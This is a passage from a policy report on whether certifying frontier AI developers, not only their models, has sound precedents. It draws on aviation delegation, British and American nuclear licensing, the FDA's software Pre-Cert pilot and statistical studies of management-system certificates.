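The product must still pass every check under this delegation. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. The manufacturer then needs a production certificate, which the FAA issues if it finds that the copies will conform to the certified design. Finally, each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the design and is in condition for safe operation. Company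 employees may do much of the work behind these certificates, but they do it by comparing an aircraft with a standard.

After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress restricted what the FAA could delegate. Since December 2020, the agency has had to review and validate the human factors assumptions behind any design feature whose failure could be catastrophic, such as how pilots will react to a warning. Until it has done so, it may not delegate the finding that the feature complies, unless the task is routine. Airliner manufacturers must also give the FAA their safety assessments of critical systems, regardless of what it has delegated, and face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each knowing violation.

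The same law removed a provision on certificates for design and production organisations, which Congress had introduced for design in 2003 and extended to production in 2012. The FAA's general list of certificates still includes one for design organisations, but a duty to disclose information about the aircraft has replaced the dedicated provision in the code. This makes American aviation an awkward precedent for certifying companies, because Congress responded to a failure of delegated certification by demanding more information about the product.

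The FAA can inspect an ODA holder at any time and for any reason. In October 2025 it issued a new version of its internal order, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), the order replaces audits at fixed intervals with continuing surveillance. The FAA plans this surveillance over a window of one to four years for each company, depending on how complex its authorisation is and how well the company has performed, including on questions about its culture.

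The FAA sets the minimum number of checks on each delegated task by multiplying the severity of a possible failure by its likelihood. It estimates likelihood from the number of corrective actions the company has not yet completed. This sends inspectors to known problems, but it makes a company with undiscovered problems look safer than it is. A regulator that set inspections of AI developers in this way would also underestimate the risk from problems no one had found.

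An ODA lasts until the date in the company's letter of designation, and the FAA may suspend or terminate it for any reason. The agency can also overrule a single decision by a delegate or take back a single task. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022, and fully restored that power in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The power to withdraw one task is valuable because a regulator may hesitate to close down a major manufacturer.

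### The British site licence

In the UK, the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 prohibits anyone from operating a reactor on a site without a nuclear site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants these licences to companies and attaches the same 36 standard conditions to each one. The conditions mostly set goals. They typically require the licensee to make and implement "adequate arrangements" for an activity such as training or maintenance. The licensee proposes the arrangements, and ONR judges whether they are adequate.

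Condition 36, on organisational capability, is the closest nuclear equivalent to the developer certificate that AI researchers have in mind. It requires the licensee to maintain enough money and staff to operate the site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that might affect safety. The licensee must classify these changes by their importance to safety and, where appropriate, justify them in writing. Merging two engineering departments can therefore require a safety justification, much as modifying a cooling pump would. Other conditions require suitably qualified staff, a management system and a nuclear safety committee to advise the licensee.

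The licence also requires the licensee to examine the plant. Condition 14 covers how the licensee produces and assesses safety cases. Condition 23 requires it to use a safety case to identify the plant's operating limits. Condition 15 requires it to review its safety cases periodically, and in practice it carries out a major review about every ten years. Even a company with excellent management would therefore break its licence if it ran a reactor without an adequate safety case.

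A British site licence has no fixed term. ONR can revoke it, but it can also act less drastically by refusing consent for a particular step, such as restarting a reactor after a maintenance shutdown, or by directing the licensee to shut down a particular operation.

### The American operating licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors under more detailed rules. Nearly all of today's American reactors obtained their licences under Part 50 of its regulations. Before a plant can operate, Part 50 requires the NRC to find, among other things, that the applicant is technically qualified to run it and that there is reasonable assurance that operating it will not endanger public health and safety. The NRC also examines the applicant's finances unless the applicant is an electric utility.

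The applicant has to submit a final safety analysis report, which describes the reactor, its operating limits and how its safety systems would perform in an accident. The report also describes the applicant's organisation, including who is responsible for what and which qualifications they need. Reviewers thus consider the company and the plant in a single application.

An appendix to Part 50 sets out 18 quality assurance criteria, covering subjects such as design control, purchasing, testing and audits. Quality assurance staff must have enough authority to identify problems and enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The independence requirement would suit AI developers well, because launch dates are one of the main pressures on the people who evaluate models.

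The NRC also stations resident inspectors at operating plants, and specialist inspectors visit to examine particular subjects. A resident inspector can watch operators on an ordinary day, so the company has less chance to prepare a good impression than it would before a scheduled audit. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed, and the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke it.

These American rules are under political pressure. In May 2025 the White House ordered the NRC to review all of its regulations and to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months, according to a report by the nuclear safety specialists Guerra and Khlaaf, published by the AI Now Institute. A separate Department of Energy programme lets companies build and operate some pilot reactors without an NRC licence.

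### Why nuclear regulators turned to safety culture

Nuclear regulators already had ways to analyse reactors when they started paying attention to organisations. As Guerra and Khlaaf recount, by 1975 a US government study, WASH-1400, had estimated the chances of damage to a reactor core, a release of radiation, and illness or death among people exposed to it. The study had serious gaps. Its data on equipment reliability were uncertain, and it overlooked causes of accidents such as earthquakes and ageing equipment.

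In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began with fairly minor equipment failures. The operators lacked the information and training to understand what was happening, and deliberately suspended the plant's most essential safety system. Reviewers concluded that no one could estimate a plant's risk from its design features alone. Safety culture later became a basic test of whether a plant was ready to operate.

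The Three Mile Island accident also improved the reputation of plant risk analysis. WASH-1400 had rated this type of accident as one of the most probable, although the NRC had since moved away from the study. The control room staff were not prepared for such an accident. Afterwards, regulators and operators paid more attention both to accident probabilities and to the organisations running the plants.

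This history supports part of the case for examining AI developers. A developer could have excellent test results for a model and still lack staff who know what to do when it behaves unexpectedly. But the history does not support the idea that a good organisation makes it unnecessary to analyse the product.

### Whether the precedents support certifying developers instead of models

The table compares what each regulator approves with what it still requires for the product.

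| Regime | What the regulator approves | What product check remains | Who inspects, and how often | What the regulator can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU design organisation approval | The firm's competence and management system for stated kinds of design work | Type certificate for each new aircraft design | EASA, through regular surveillance; the firm's own monitoring function between visits | The whole approval |
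| US Organization Designation Authorization | A company unit's power to perform listed tasks for the FAA | Type, production and airworthiness certificates | FAA, through continuing surveillance planned over one to four years, and at any time it chooses | The whole authorisation, one task or one decision |
| UK nuclear site licence | A company's operation of nuclear plant on a particular site | Safety cases for the plant, with a major review about every ten years | ONR inspectors, through planned inspections during the year | The licence, or permission for a particular operation |
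| US nuclear operating licence | A qualified company's operation of a particular reactor | Safety analysis report and operating limits | NRC resident inspectors at the plant, plus visiting specialists | The licence, in whole or in part |

All four regimes examine the product as well as the company, so they are precedents for certifying AI developers alongside their models. Someone who wants to certify developers instead of models has to argue that no one can adequately test the models.

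Aviation is a poor precedent for that argument. The FAA has standards but too few staff, so it delegates the work of applying them. Inspectors can reopen a file and check whether a delegate applied the requirements correctly. If an AI regulator gave developers similar privileges today, the developers' staff would often have no agreed requirements to apply. American law also limits delegation where a critical system depends on assumptions that the FAA has not yet validated. Much of what worries people about frontier models depends on similarly unvalidated assumptions, so the aviation approach would give developers the least freedom in the areas where an organisational certificate is supposed to help most.

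The British nuclear licence is a better precedent. Instead of relying on one pass mark for every reactor, ONR expects each licensee to make the safety case for its own plant, and its specialists judge whether that case is convincing. A similar AI licence could require a developer to show that it is capable as an organisation and to submit a safety case for each important model, so the regulator would not have to wait for a standard test that might never arrive. The safety cases would still need good evidence about the model. AI developers have less of it than nuclear engineers, who can use well-understood physics and decades of records on how pumps and valves fail, so an AI regulator might have to reject many safety cases or accept weak ones.

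In a report on AI companies' demand for nuclear power, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety, explore the trade-offs between possible designs and communicate why the plant is safe. They therefore oppose using language models to draft licensing documents more quickly, since this could produce the paperwork without the reasoning, and even a tiny mistake could have catastrophic consequences. Their argument suggests that anyone applying the nuclear model to AI developers would need to preserve this purpose. A developer could also produce the paperwork without the reasoning if it had a model write the safety case for its successor.

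Guerra and Khlaaf also warn about conflicts of interest. AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they want to power their data centres, and Guerra and Khlaaf fear this could compromise those firms' safety culture and readiness to hold a licence. They are equally concerned that the White House has reduced the NRC's independence and pressed it to approve reactors quickly. A licensing regime for frontier AI would face the same pressure from the start, because governments that see AI as a race with China have a reason to want their own developers to pass.

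## The US trial of certifying medical software firms before their products

Between 2017 and 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to appraise companies that make medical software, so that it could later review their products more lightly or not at all. Pre-Cert is the closest test of organisational certification in another field of software. No permanent programme followed. The FDA lacked the legal powers to run one and found that appraising a company could not replace some parts of the product review.

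### Why the FDA wanted to start with the company

The pilot covered software that does a medical job without being part of a medical machine, such as a program that looks for disease in a scan. It did not cover the software that drives an infusion pump. The pilot's working model, FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), starts from the premise that software products change too fast to review one at a time. Developers modify software every few weeks or months, while changes to hardware take months or years.

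Under the FDA's proposal, products from precertified companies would still have to meet the same legal test of safety and effectiveness, but the FDA would collect some of the evidence from the company instead of from each submission. Much of the paperwork in an ordinary submission is meant to show that the developer works in an orderly, repeatable way. If appraisers had already established that, reviewers could concentrate on what was specific to the product.

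This plan was based on the assumption that if a company rigorously and consistently applies the right processes for developing, monitoring and maintaining software, its software will be safe and effective. The FDA stated this assumption in its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), and treated it as a starting point for the pilot rather than something to test. Supporters of certifying AI developers assume much the same thing.

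### How the appraisal was meant to work

The FDA chose nine participants in September 2017, according to its *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program Frequently Asked Questions*. They included Pear Therapeutics, a maker of digital treatments, and, as Healthcare Dive reported, Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson. The FDA chose only nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it collects identical information from ten or more people or organisations.

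The working model set out five principles of excellence for judging a company:

- **Product quality:** it develops, tests and maintains its software to a very high standard.
- **Patient safety:** it treats safety as a critical factor in all its decisions.
- **Clinical responsibility:** it evaluates products responsibly on patients and pays attention to labelling and ease of use.
- **Cybersecurity responsibility:** it protects its products and deals with security problems early.
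- **Proactive culture:** it monitors its products, finds out what users need and keeps learning.

Twelve more concrete domains supported these principles, including leadership, risk management, change control and the handling of outsourced work.

The company would first define which part of its business was to be appraised, because the FDA recognised that business units in a large firm can differ a good deal in culture. It would then explain how it met each requirement and supply its own performance indicators, with targets and trends. Appraisers would spend two to five days interviewing clinical and technical staff, and would look at particular products to see how the company had applied its processes. The FDA wrote that the appraisal was "not intended to serve as an audit", and that its main purpose was not to collect evidence of non-compliance.

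Letting companies choose their own indicators made the scheme flexible but the results harder to interpret. In one example from the working model, a company wants to show that its developers learn from how people use its software. It measures this by how quickly it brings changes to market and whether users react positively to new features. Both measures could improve while the software's medical advice got worse. The company also tracks critical defects and complaints, which are more directly related to safety, but an appraiser would have to decide how much weight to give each measure.

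Precertification would not have lasted indefinitely. The FDA planned to collect summaries of the indicators periodically, perhaps every quarter, without publishing them. It could appraise a company again after a merger, a significant restructuring or recurring problems for patients. It also expected to reassess a company's precertification if its products repeatedly failed their reviews.

### Which products would have escaped review

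The FDA proposed two levels of precertification. Both required excellence on all five principles. Level 1 was for companies with a limited record of delivering products, and Level 2 was for those with a proven record. Even a company that had never sold a medical device could reach Level 1.

How much review a product needed would depend on the company's level and the product's risk. To rate risk, the FDA borrowed a four-step international scale based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the medical decision. A company would classify its own product, and an FDA team would confirm the category.

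| Risk type | Example of what the software does | First version, Level 1 company | First version, Level 2 company | Major change, Level 2 company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Diagnoses or treats a critical condition | Streamlined review | Streamlined review | Streamlined review |
| III | Diagnoses or treats a serious condition | Streamlined review | Streamlined review | No review |
| II | Diagnoses or treats a non-serious condition | Streamlined review | No review | No review |
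| I | Provides information about a non-serious condition | No review | No review | No review |

Minor changes would have needed no review at any risk level. Type II also includes software that provides information about critical conditions, so a Level 2 company could have launched a program to inform the care of dying patients without the FDA reviewing it first.

In a streamlined review, reviewers would still have examined the software's clinical performance, the hazards of its intended use, its security threats, its architecture and its instructions, but not material about the company's general development process. After launch, the company would have monitored the product and shared its analysis with the FDA. For example, if a program that detects disease in scans had begun to raise more false alarms, the company would have been expected to notice the trend, find the defect and issue an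 update.

### Objections from senators and industry

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA about the scheme in October 2018. According to *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices* (2018), from Warren's office, they supported updating the rules but questioned how certifying developers instead of products would keep those products safe. They also asked whether the FDA had the legal authority for the scheme and the capacity to oversee products after launch. Their description of the scheme as certifying developers instead of products was accurate only for products that would have had no review, since the working model published three months later kept product reviews for riskier software.

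The FDA replied in June 2019 that precertification was critical for smart oversight of a rapidly changing field, MedTech Dive reported. The senators were not satisfied and sent 18 more questions that October. *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight* (2019), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists continuing concerns about whether the scheme could adequately protect the public and whether existing law allowed the pilot.

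Some people in the industry also had doubts. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported that at least one medical technology group thought the FDA should need approval from Congress before launching the programme. In Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program*, a lawyer for device companies said the agency was offering faster approvals in exchange for more authority over companies. He wanted companies to understand that trade-off, though he did not say it was necessarily wrong.

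The FDA had acknowledged in the working model that it might need new powers to run the full programme. For the pilot, it relied on De Novo classification, an existing route to market for new types of device. Its answers to other public comments were often provisional. When commenters asked it to prioritise patient safety and clinical responsibility, it said it would explore how to do so during testing. It was still considering how to appraise companies whose products use machine learning.

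### What the tests found

The FDA first tested the faster route on submissions it had already reviewed. In *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot*, Mulero (2019) reported that the agency ran this test in May 2019 to see whether the route gave the same assurance as the ordinary one. In mock reviews, staff used a summary of a company appraisal and a shortened package about the product, and they generally reported that these were enough to reach a decision, according to the FDA's *Software Precertification Program 2019 Mid-Year Update* (2019). In a presentation that September, *U.S. FDA Update*, the FDA's Jeff Shuren (2019) described the early appraisals as promising but too few for firm conclusions.

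The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported less encouraging findings. When the agency compared ordinary reviews with mock streamlined ones, the amount of extra information reviewers needed to reach a comparable result varied, and the FDA was still looking for the reasons. Companies had plenty of measures of reliability and user experience, but the FDA had more trouble finding measures of whether their software benefited patients' health.

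The FDA also concluded that reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without further examination, or a detailed appraisal report to study alongside the product. Summaries of intermediate length left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not seen an appraisal themselves. An outsider reading an AI developer's certificate has not seen the appraisal either, and usually has only the short version.

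These tests put no patients at risk, because every real product went through ordinary review. The FDA did not plan to precertify any firm during the 2019 tests. According to MobiHealthNews, Pear Therapeutics announced that Somryst, its treatment for chronic insomnia, would be the first product submitted through the new pathway, but the FDA designed the tests so that the mock review could not affect whether a product was authorised.

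### Why the FDA did not make it permanent

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and attributed much of the difficulty to limits on its legal powers. It could not make participants provide anything beyond what the law already required, so it depended on voluntary information that was hard to compare between companies. The pilot also had few products to test because it had only nine participants and could use only the De Novo route.

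Another problem was that when the FDA authorises a new type of device through De Novo, it sets special requirements that also apply to later devices of the same type. Requirements written for a volunteer in the pilot would therefore have bound competitors that had never taken part. The FDA could neither test the approach on a broad range of products nor limit its effects to the participants, and it concluded that the working model was impractical under existing law.

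The trial's findings on measurement are more important for AI, because new legislation would not automatically fix the problems it found. The FDA deliberately set no criteria for the first appraisals, hoping to learn from them which criteria to use, but the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency gathered more than 250 indicators and metrics from the participants, public comments and published research. Many overlapped, because companies used different words and formulas for similar things. The agency sorted the common ones into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returning users to an earlier version after a bad release).

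When appraising companies, the FDA learned more from indicators of whether a process worked over time than from written procedures alone. In-person visits were considerably more thorough than remote appraisals, though remote ones were still useful. Some companies could show that they followed a documented process, while more mature ones could point to times when their data had led them to improve a product. An appraiser would learn more about an AI developer by asking for such an example than by asking only for its risk policy.

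But the FDA found that even a good appraisal could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It found these reviews particularly valuable for riskier and novel devices. The agency also needed to do more work to identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. This was a considerable retreat from the 2019 plan, under which Level 2 companies would have launched some moderate-risk products without review. The FDA still thought appraisals could reduce the number of product reviews and shorten the rest, if Congress gave it the authority.

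In an opinion article, Steve Silverman, who used to run device compliance at the FDA, conceded that the pilot had made little impact but argued for reviving it with more support from Congress (Silverman, *Digital Health Precertification*).

### How far the result carries over to frontier AI

The pilot is weak evidence about whether certification works. Companies volunteered for it, so it reveals little about those that would rather avoid scrutiny or deceive an appraiser. The FDA also judged the new approach by whether it led reviewers to the same decisions as ordinary review, not by what happened to patients. The pilot did not show whether companies with better appraisals harmed fewer people, or how often a badly run company would pass.

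A larger trial would not be easy to arrange for frontier AI, because the US has so few frontier developers that a scheme including all of them would have only about as many participants as Pre-Cert. Including every developer would avoid the problem of relying on volunteers, but there would be too few companies to compare good and bad ones reliably.

The harms are different too. Medical software has a stated purpose and a known group of patients, and many of its failures show up as complaints or wrong results that the company can correct with an update. The FDA relied on this when it proposed moving some scrutiny from before launch to afterwards. An AI developer could also fix everyday errors with updates, but an update would not undo a biological attack or recover stolen model weights, so monitoring after release is a poor substitute for checking for those dangers beforehand.

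The FDA's difficulty in defining excellence is more relevant. The agency had long experience with medical devices, and the companies were cooperative, yet five years after launching the pilot it still had no fixed criteria for an appraisal. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty without an established product review to fall back on, which the FDA had.

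## Whether certified organisations perform better: statistical studies

Companies in other industries have held management-system certificates for decades, so researchers can compare how much harm certified and uncertified organisations cause, which the FDA's pilot did not do. The most encouraging results are for workplace safety, where certified sites have fewer injuries. Results for pollution are mixed, and one large voluntary scheme attracted the dirtier companies in its industry. None of this research covers AI developers or catastrophic accidents.

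### Two reasons a certified company might be safer

A certified company may have fewer accidents than an uncertified one because safer companies are more likely to seek certificates, which researchers call a selection effect. Alternatively, the company may have become safer by preparing for the audit and running the system that the standard requires, which is a treatment effect.

A customer choosing between two suppliers can benefit from either effect, since the customer only wants to know which supplier is safer. But a government considering compulsory certification should mostly care about the treatment effect. If every frontier developer had to apply, applying would not distinguish one developer from another, although the audit might still exclude some bad ones.

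Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A company with a poor record may want a certificate more than one with a good record does, because it has more to gain from looking respectable.

Choosing at random which companies get certified would separate the two effects most cleanly. Researchers have run randomised experiments on auditors and inspections, but in the certification studies the companies chose whether to get certified, so the researchers had to correct for that choice statistically.

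### Safety certificates and injuries

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. It required companies to have certain procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces, and that certification then reduced the number of cases by an estimated 20%. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%.

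To estimate certification's effect on injuries, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. For example, if injuries fell from 10 to 7 a year at certified sites and from 10 to 9 at their matches, the researchers would attribute two of the three avoided injuries to certification and the third to factors that improved safety in both groups.

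This method accounts well for fixed differences between workplaces, but not for changes that happen at the same time as certification. A new plant manager might replace the dangerous machines and also apply for the certificate, and any drop in injuries due to the new machines would then look like an effect of certification. The Bureau's figures also come from injury records that employers keep, so a site that discouraged its workers from reporting injuries would look safer than it was.

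An average difference of 20% is also a weak predictor of injuries at any one workplace. If uncertified sites averaged five injuries a year and certified sites averaged four, chance alone would still give a certified site more injuries than an uncertified one in about 31% of comparisons.

IWH's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* describes University of British Columbia research that found a similar effect for COR, a safety certification programme in British Columbia. Between 2005 and 2012, certified firms had 12 to 17% fewer injuries serious enough to require time off work. The largest reductions were in forestry and construction, the most hazardous sectors. There was no difference in claims for medical costs alone. This is some evidence against one kind of manipulation, in which firms give injured workers light duties to avoid recording time off, because that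 would have increased the number of medical-only claims.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) is an event study of 211 listed US manufacturers that held the safety certificate. An event study compares a company's performance around the time of an event with what would otherwise be expected. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved after certification. The gains were larger in companies whose operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one step quickly affects the next. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since a developer's models, tools and safeguards also interact in complicated ways, but the companies studied were all manufacturers that had chosen to be certified.

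### Quality certificates and company survival

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied the ISO 9001 quality standard in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than the non-adopters they were matched with. An earlier version of the paper reports that surviving adopters also grew faster in sales, employment and payroll.

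Levine and Toffel dealt with selection by estimating how likely each company was to adopt the standard in a given year. Their estimates drew on injury rates and injury costs from the previous two years, among other data, according to the online appendix to *Quality Management and Job Quality*. They could therefore avoid comparing a company with a good safety record to one with a bad record. Matching companies on their managers' plans is much harder. A company that expects to grow has more reason to pay for a certificate and may also be less likely to fail.

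Even if the certificate caused the growth, it may not have done so by improving the products. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a company could win their business with the certificate while making the same goods as before. An AI developer could similarly win government or corporate contracts with a certificate that had no effect on its models.

### Environmental certificates

ISO 14001 requires a site to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems, but not to show that it pollutes less. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined whether certified sites obeyed the law more often. They studied 3,709 US facilities covered by clean air rules, of which 151 held the certificate by December 2001. For each facility, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed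 it as out of compliance.

They found that facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, so the certificate did not simply attract the best sites. Facilities that had been in compliance for all of 1995 and 1996, or for none of that time, were the least likely to join. Facilities that received more government inspections were also more likely to join.

Potoski and Prakash corrected for this with a two-step model. The first step estimates what led each facility to seek certification, and the second uses that estimate to adjust the comparison of compliance. They concluded that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year. Before adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from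 the statistical adjustment.

The model separates selection from treatment partly by assuming that a facility's past emissions affected its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by noting that clean air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution, and they say their results do not depend on it. Without it, however, the model relies on another assumption, about the statistical distribution of the factors they did not observe. Some of the 151 facilities may also have been certified partway through the two years in which Potoski and Prakash measured compliance.

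In a separate study of emissions, *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared over 3,000 facilities. They found that those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, after controlling for past emissions and compliance. They describe the standard's monitoring and sanctions as weak, so even a fairly undemanding scheme may have some effect.

Later research suggests the effect is less general. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu) found that, among US makers of transport equipment, the certificate reduced on-site toxic releases only at the 10% of sites that released the most. It did not reduce off-site releases. A certificate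 might therefore lead a site to deal with its most visible problem and neglect the rest.

How well an organisation implements a standard seems to matter more than whether it is certified. Researchers grouped ISO 14001-certified facilities by how well they had implemented the standard, and found that the good implementers had better environmental performance than uncertified facilities. The poor implementers did not, and neither did certified facilities as a whole. This is the clearest statistical evidence of decoupling. Good and poor implementers hold the same certificate, so anyone relying on it cannot tell them apart.

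### A scheme that attracted the dirtier companies

The main US chemical trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other events had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Like ISO 14001, the codes set no performance levels, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress in a report that its chief executive signed, and no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

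King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's reported toxic releases by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared the total with what they would expect for its size and part of the industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, as were larger and better-known firms. Membership was therefore, if anything, a weak sign that a firm polluted more than expected.

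Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to the rest of their sector. The gap was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. It was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left after the programme began. King and Lenox are more confident that membership did not help than that it made firms worse.

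The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After Responsible Care began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

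Responsible Care resembles a voluntary pledge by AI developers more than a certificate, because no auditor was involved. Potoski and Prakash think outside audits may explain why ISO 14001 did better, though they have no direct evidence. King and Lenox suspect that schemes like Responsible Care need penalties from "informed outsiders". They contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's safety body, which could rely on the NRC to act against a plant that ignored INPO.

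| Study | Who joined | What happened after they joined |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, OHSAS 18001 | Workplaces that already had fewer injuries than similar ones | 20% fewer injury and illness cases |
| Levine and Toffel, ISO 9001 | Compared with non-adopters matched on past records | Much better survival |
| Potoski and Prakash, ISO 14001 and compliance | Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance, after adjustment |
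| King and Lenox, Responsible Care | Dirtier firms were more likely to join | No faster improvement than non-members, and possibly slower |

Publication bias may also make the benefits of certification look larger than they are. Reviewers of the ISO 14001 research have complained that many studies repeat similar methods in a few countries and reach predictably optimistic results.

### Measuring safety culture

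If poor implementation is the main weakness of certificates, an auditor might try to measure safety culture directly, usually with a staff survey. Employees rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can stop work if I have a safety concern", and the surveyor averages the answers for each department or site. The averages reflect what employees believe about their workplace, or are willing to say about it, at the time of the survey, but do not directly measure what employees do.

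Survey scores would be useful for certification only if better scores went with safer operation. Evidence that culture affects safety had long come more from chemical plants than from nuclear ones. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) examined the question for US nuclear power. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO.

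Correlations are difficult to interpret in a small industry. Suppose a researcher surveyed 60 plants and found a correlation of −0.3 between culture scores and unplanned shutdowns, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. The scores would account for only 9% of the variation in shutdowns. Allowing for chance, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.51 to −0.05. The researcher also couldn't tell whether a better culture had reduced shutdowns, because staff may give their plant higher scores after a year with few shutdowns.

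It can also be unclear whether a given answer is a good sign or a bad one. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, research for the NRC, looked for a link between human performance and whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. A plant where employees raise many concerns may have serious problems, or its employees may just trust their managers enough to speak up. Similarly, staff at a complacent AI developer might give it excellent scores because they had not noticed its problems.

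Surveys may work better for starting a conversation. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a department at a nuclear plant with an apparent safety culture problem. A key part of the department's response was a survey, which Carroll presents as an opportunity for self-assessment and learning. The department needed honest answers to understand its problem.

That reason would be weaker if a certificate depended on the score. Without asking anyone to lie, managers could hold the survey just after a safety campaign, send it to the departments most likely to answer well, or remind everyone how a bad result would hurt the company. Employees who own shares in an AI developer, or whose product cannot launch without the certificate, also have reasons to answer favourably. A company could also train its staff in the language of safety culture, which would be more likely to improve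 their survey answers than the way they work.

An auditor could make a staff survey harder to inflate by choosing who takes part, keeping individual answers from managers and changing the questions each year. Comparing the answers with records would also help. If 90% of staff say that anyone can delay a release, the auditor can ask when someone last did so and what happened to them. The company would have less to gain from inflating the results if the auditor used the survey to decide what to investigate instead of setting a pass mark.

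### From common injuries to rare catastrophes

Injuries are easier to study statistically because they are common. If uncertified sites averaged five injuries a year and certified sites averaged four, a researcher would need to observe only about 70 sites of each kind for one year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that sites otherwise differ only by chance, so a real study would need more sites.

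Suppose instead that an uncertified AI developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that certification halved it. That effect would be much larger than any the injury studies found. But to have the same chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about 47,000 years of operation by certified developers and as many by uncertified ones. With four developers of each kind, collecting that much data would take nearly 12,000 years.

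A decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that developers had reduced their risk. Eight developers would together have about a 92% chance of avoiding one if none of them had halved its risk, and a 96% chance if all of them had. King and Lenox had the same difficulty with chemical plants, so they used routine emissions to judge performance, explaining that "accidents are rare and thus provide little information about the firm's performance".

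Common harms can substitute for rare disasters as a measure only if the same practices prevent both. A refinery can reduce falls by marking its walkways and making everyone hold the handrail, but neither will stop a tank from exploding. Some practices probably help with both, such as investigating near misses and letting junior staff stop work. An AI developer with these practices may catch more everyday errors and be more likely to notice an unexpected dangerous capability in a model. This is plausible, but the certification studies did not test it.

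Even if the 20% reduction in injuries carried over to catastrophes, a developer with a 1% annual chance of causing one would still have a 0.8% chance after certification. That reduction is well worth having, but it would not justify treating a certified developer as safe.

### What so few developers mean for a statistical test

Even with better data on harms, the small number of frontier AI developers would make it hard to study them statistically. Viswanathan and colleagues could draw on national injury data, and King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the US.

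Suppose that four of eight developers were certified and that all eight could be ranked perfectly by safety. If certification had no relation to safety, the probability that the four certified developers would rank as either the top four or the bottom four would be 2 in 70, or about 3%. Such a perfect separation would be just statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the fourth and fifth developers swapped places, the result would no longer be significant. With six developers, three of them certified, even a perfect separation would not be significant.

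Correlations would be no better. Suppose the imaginary researcher who surveyed 60 nuclear plants surveyed eight AI developers instead and found the same correlation of −0.3. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.83 to 0.51, so the researcher could not tell whether a good safety culture went with fewer incidents or more.

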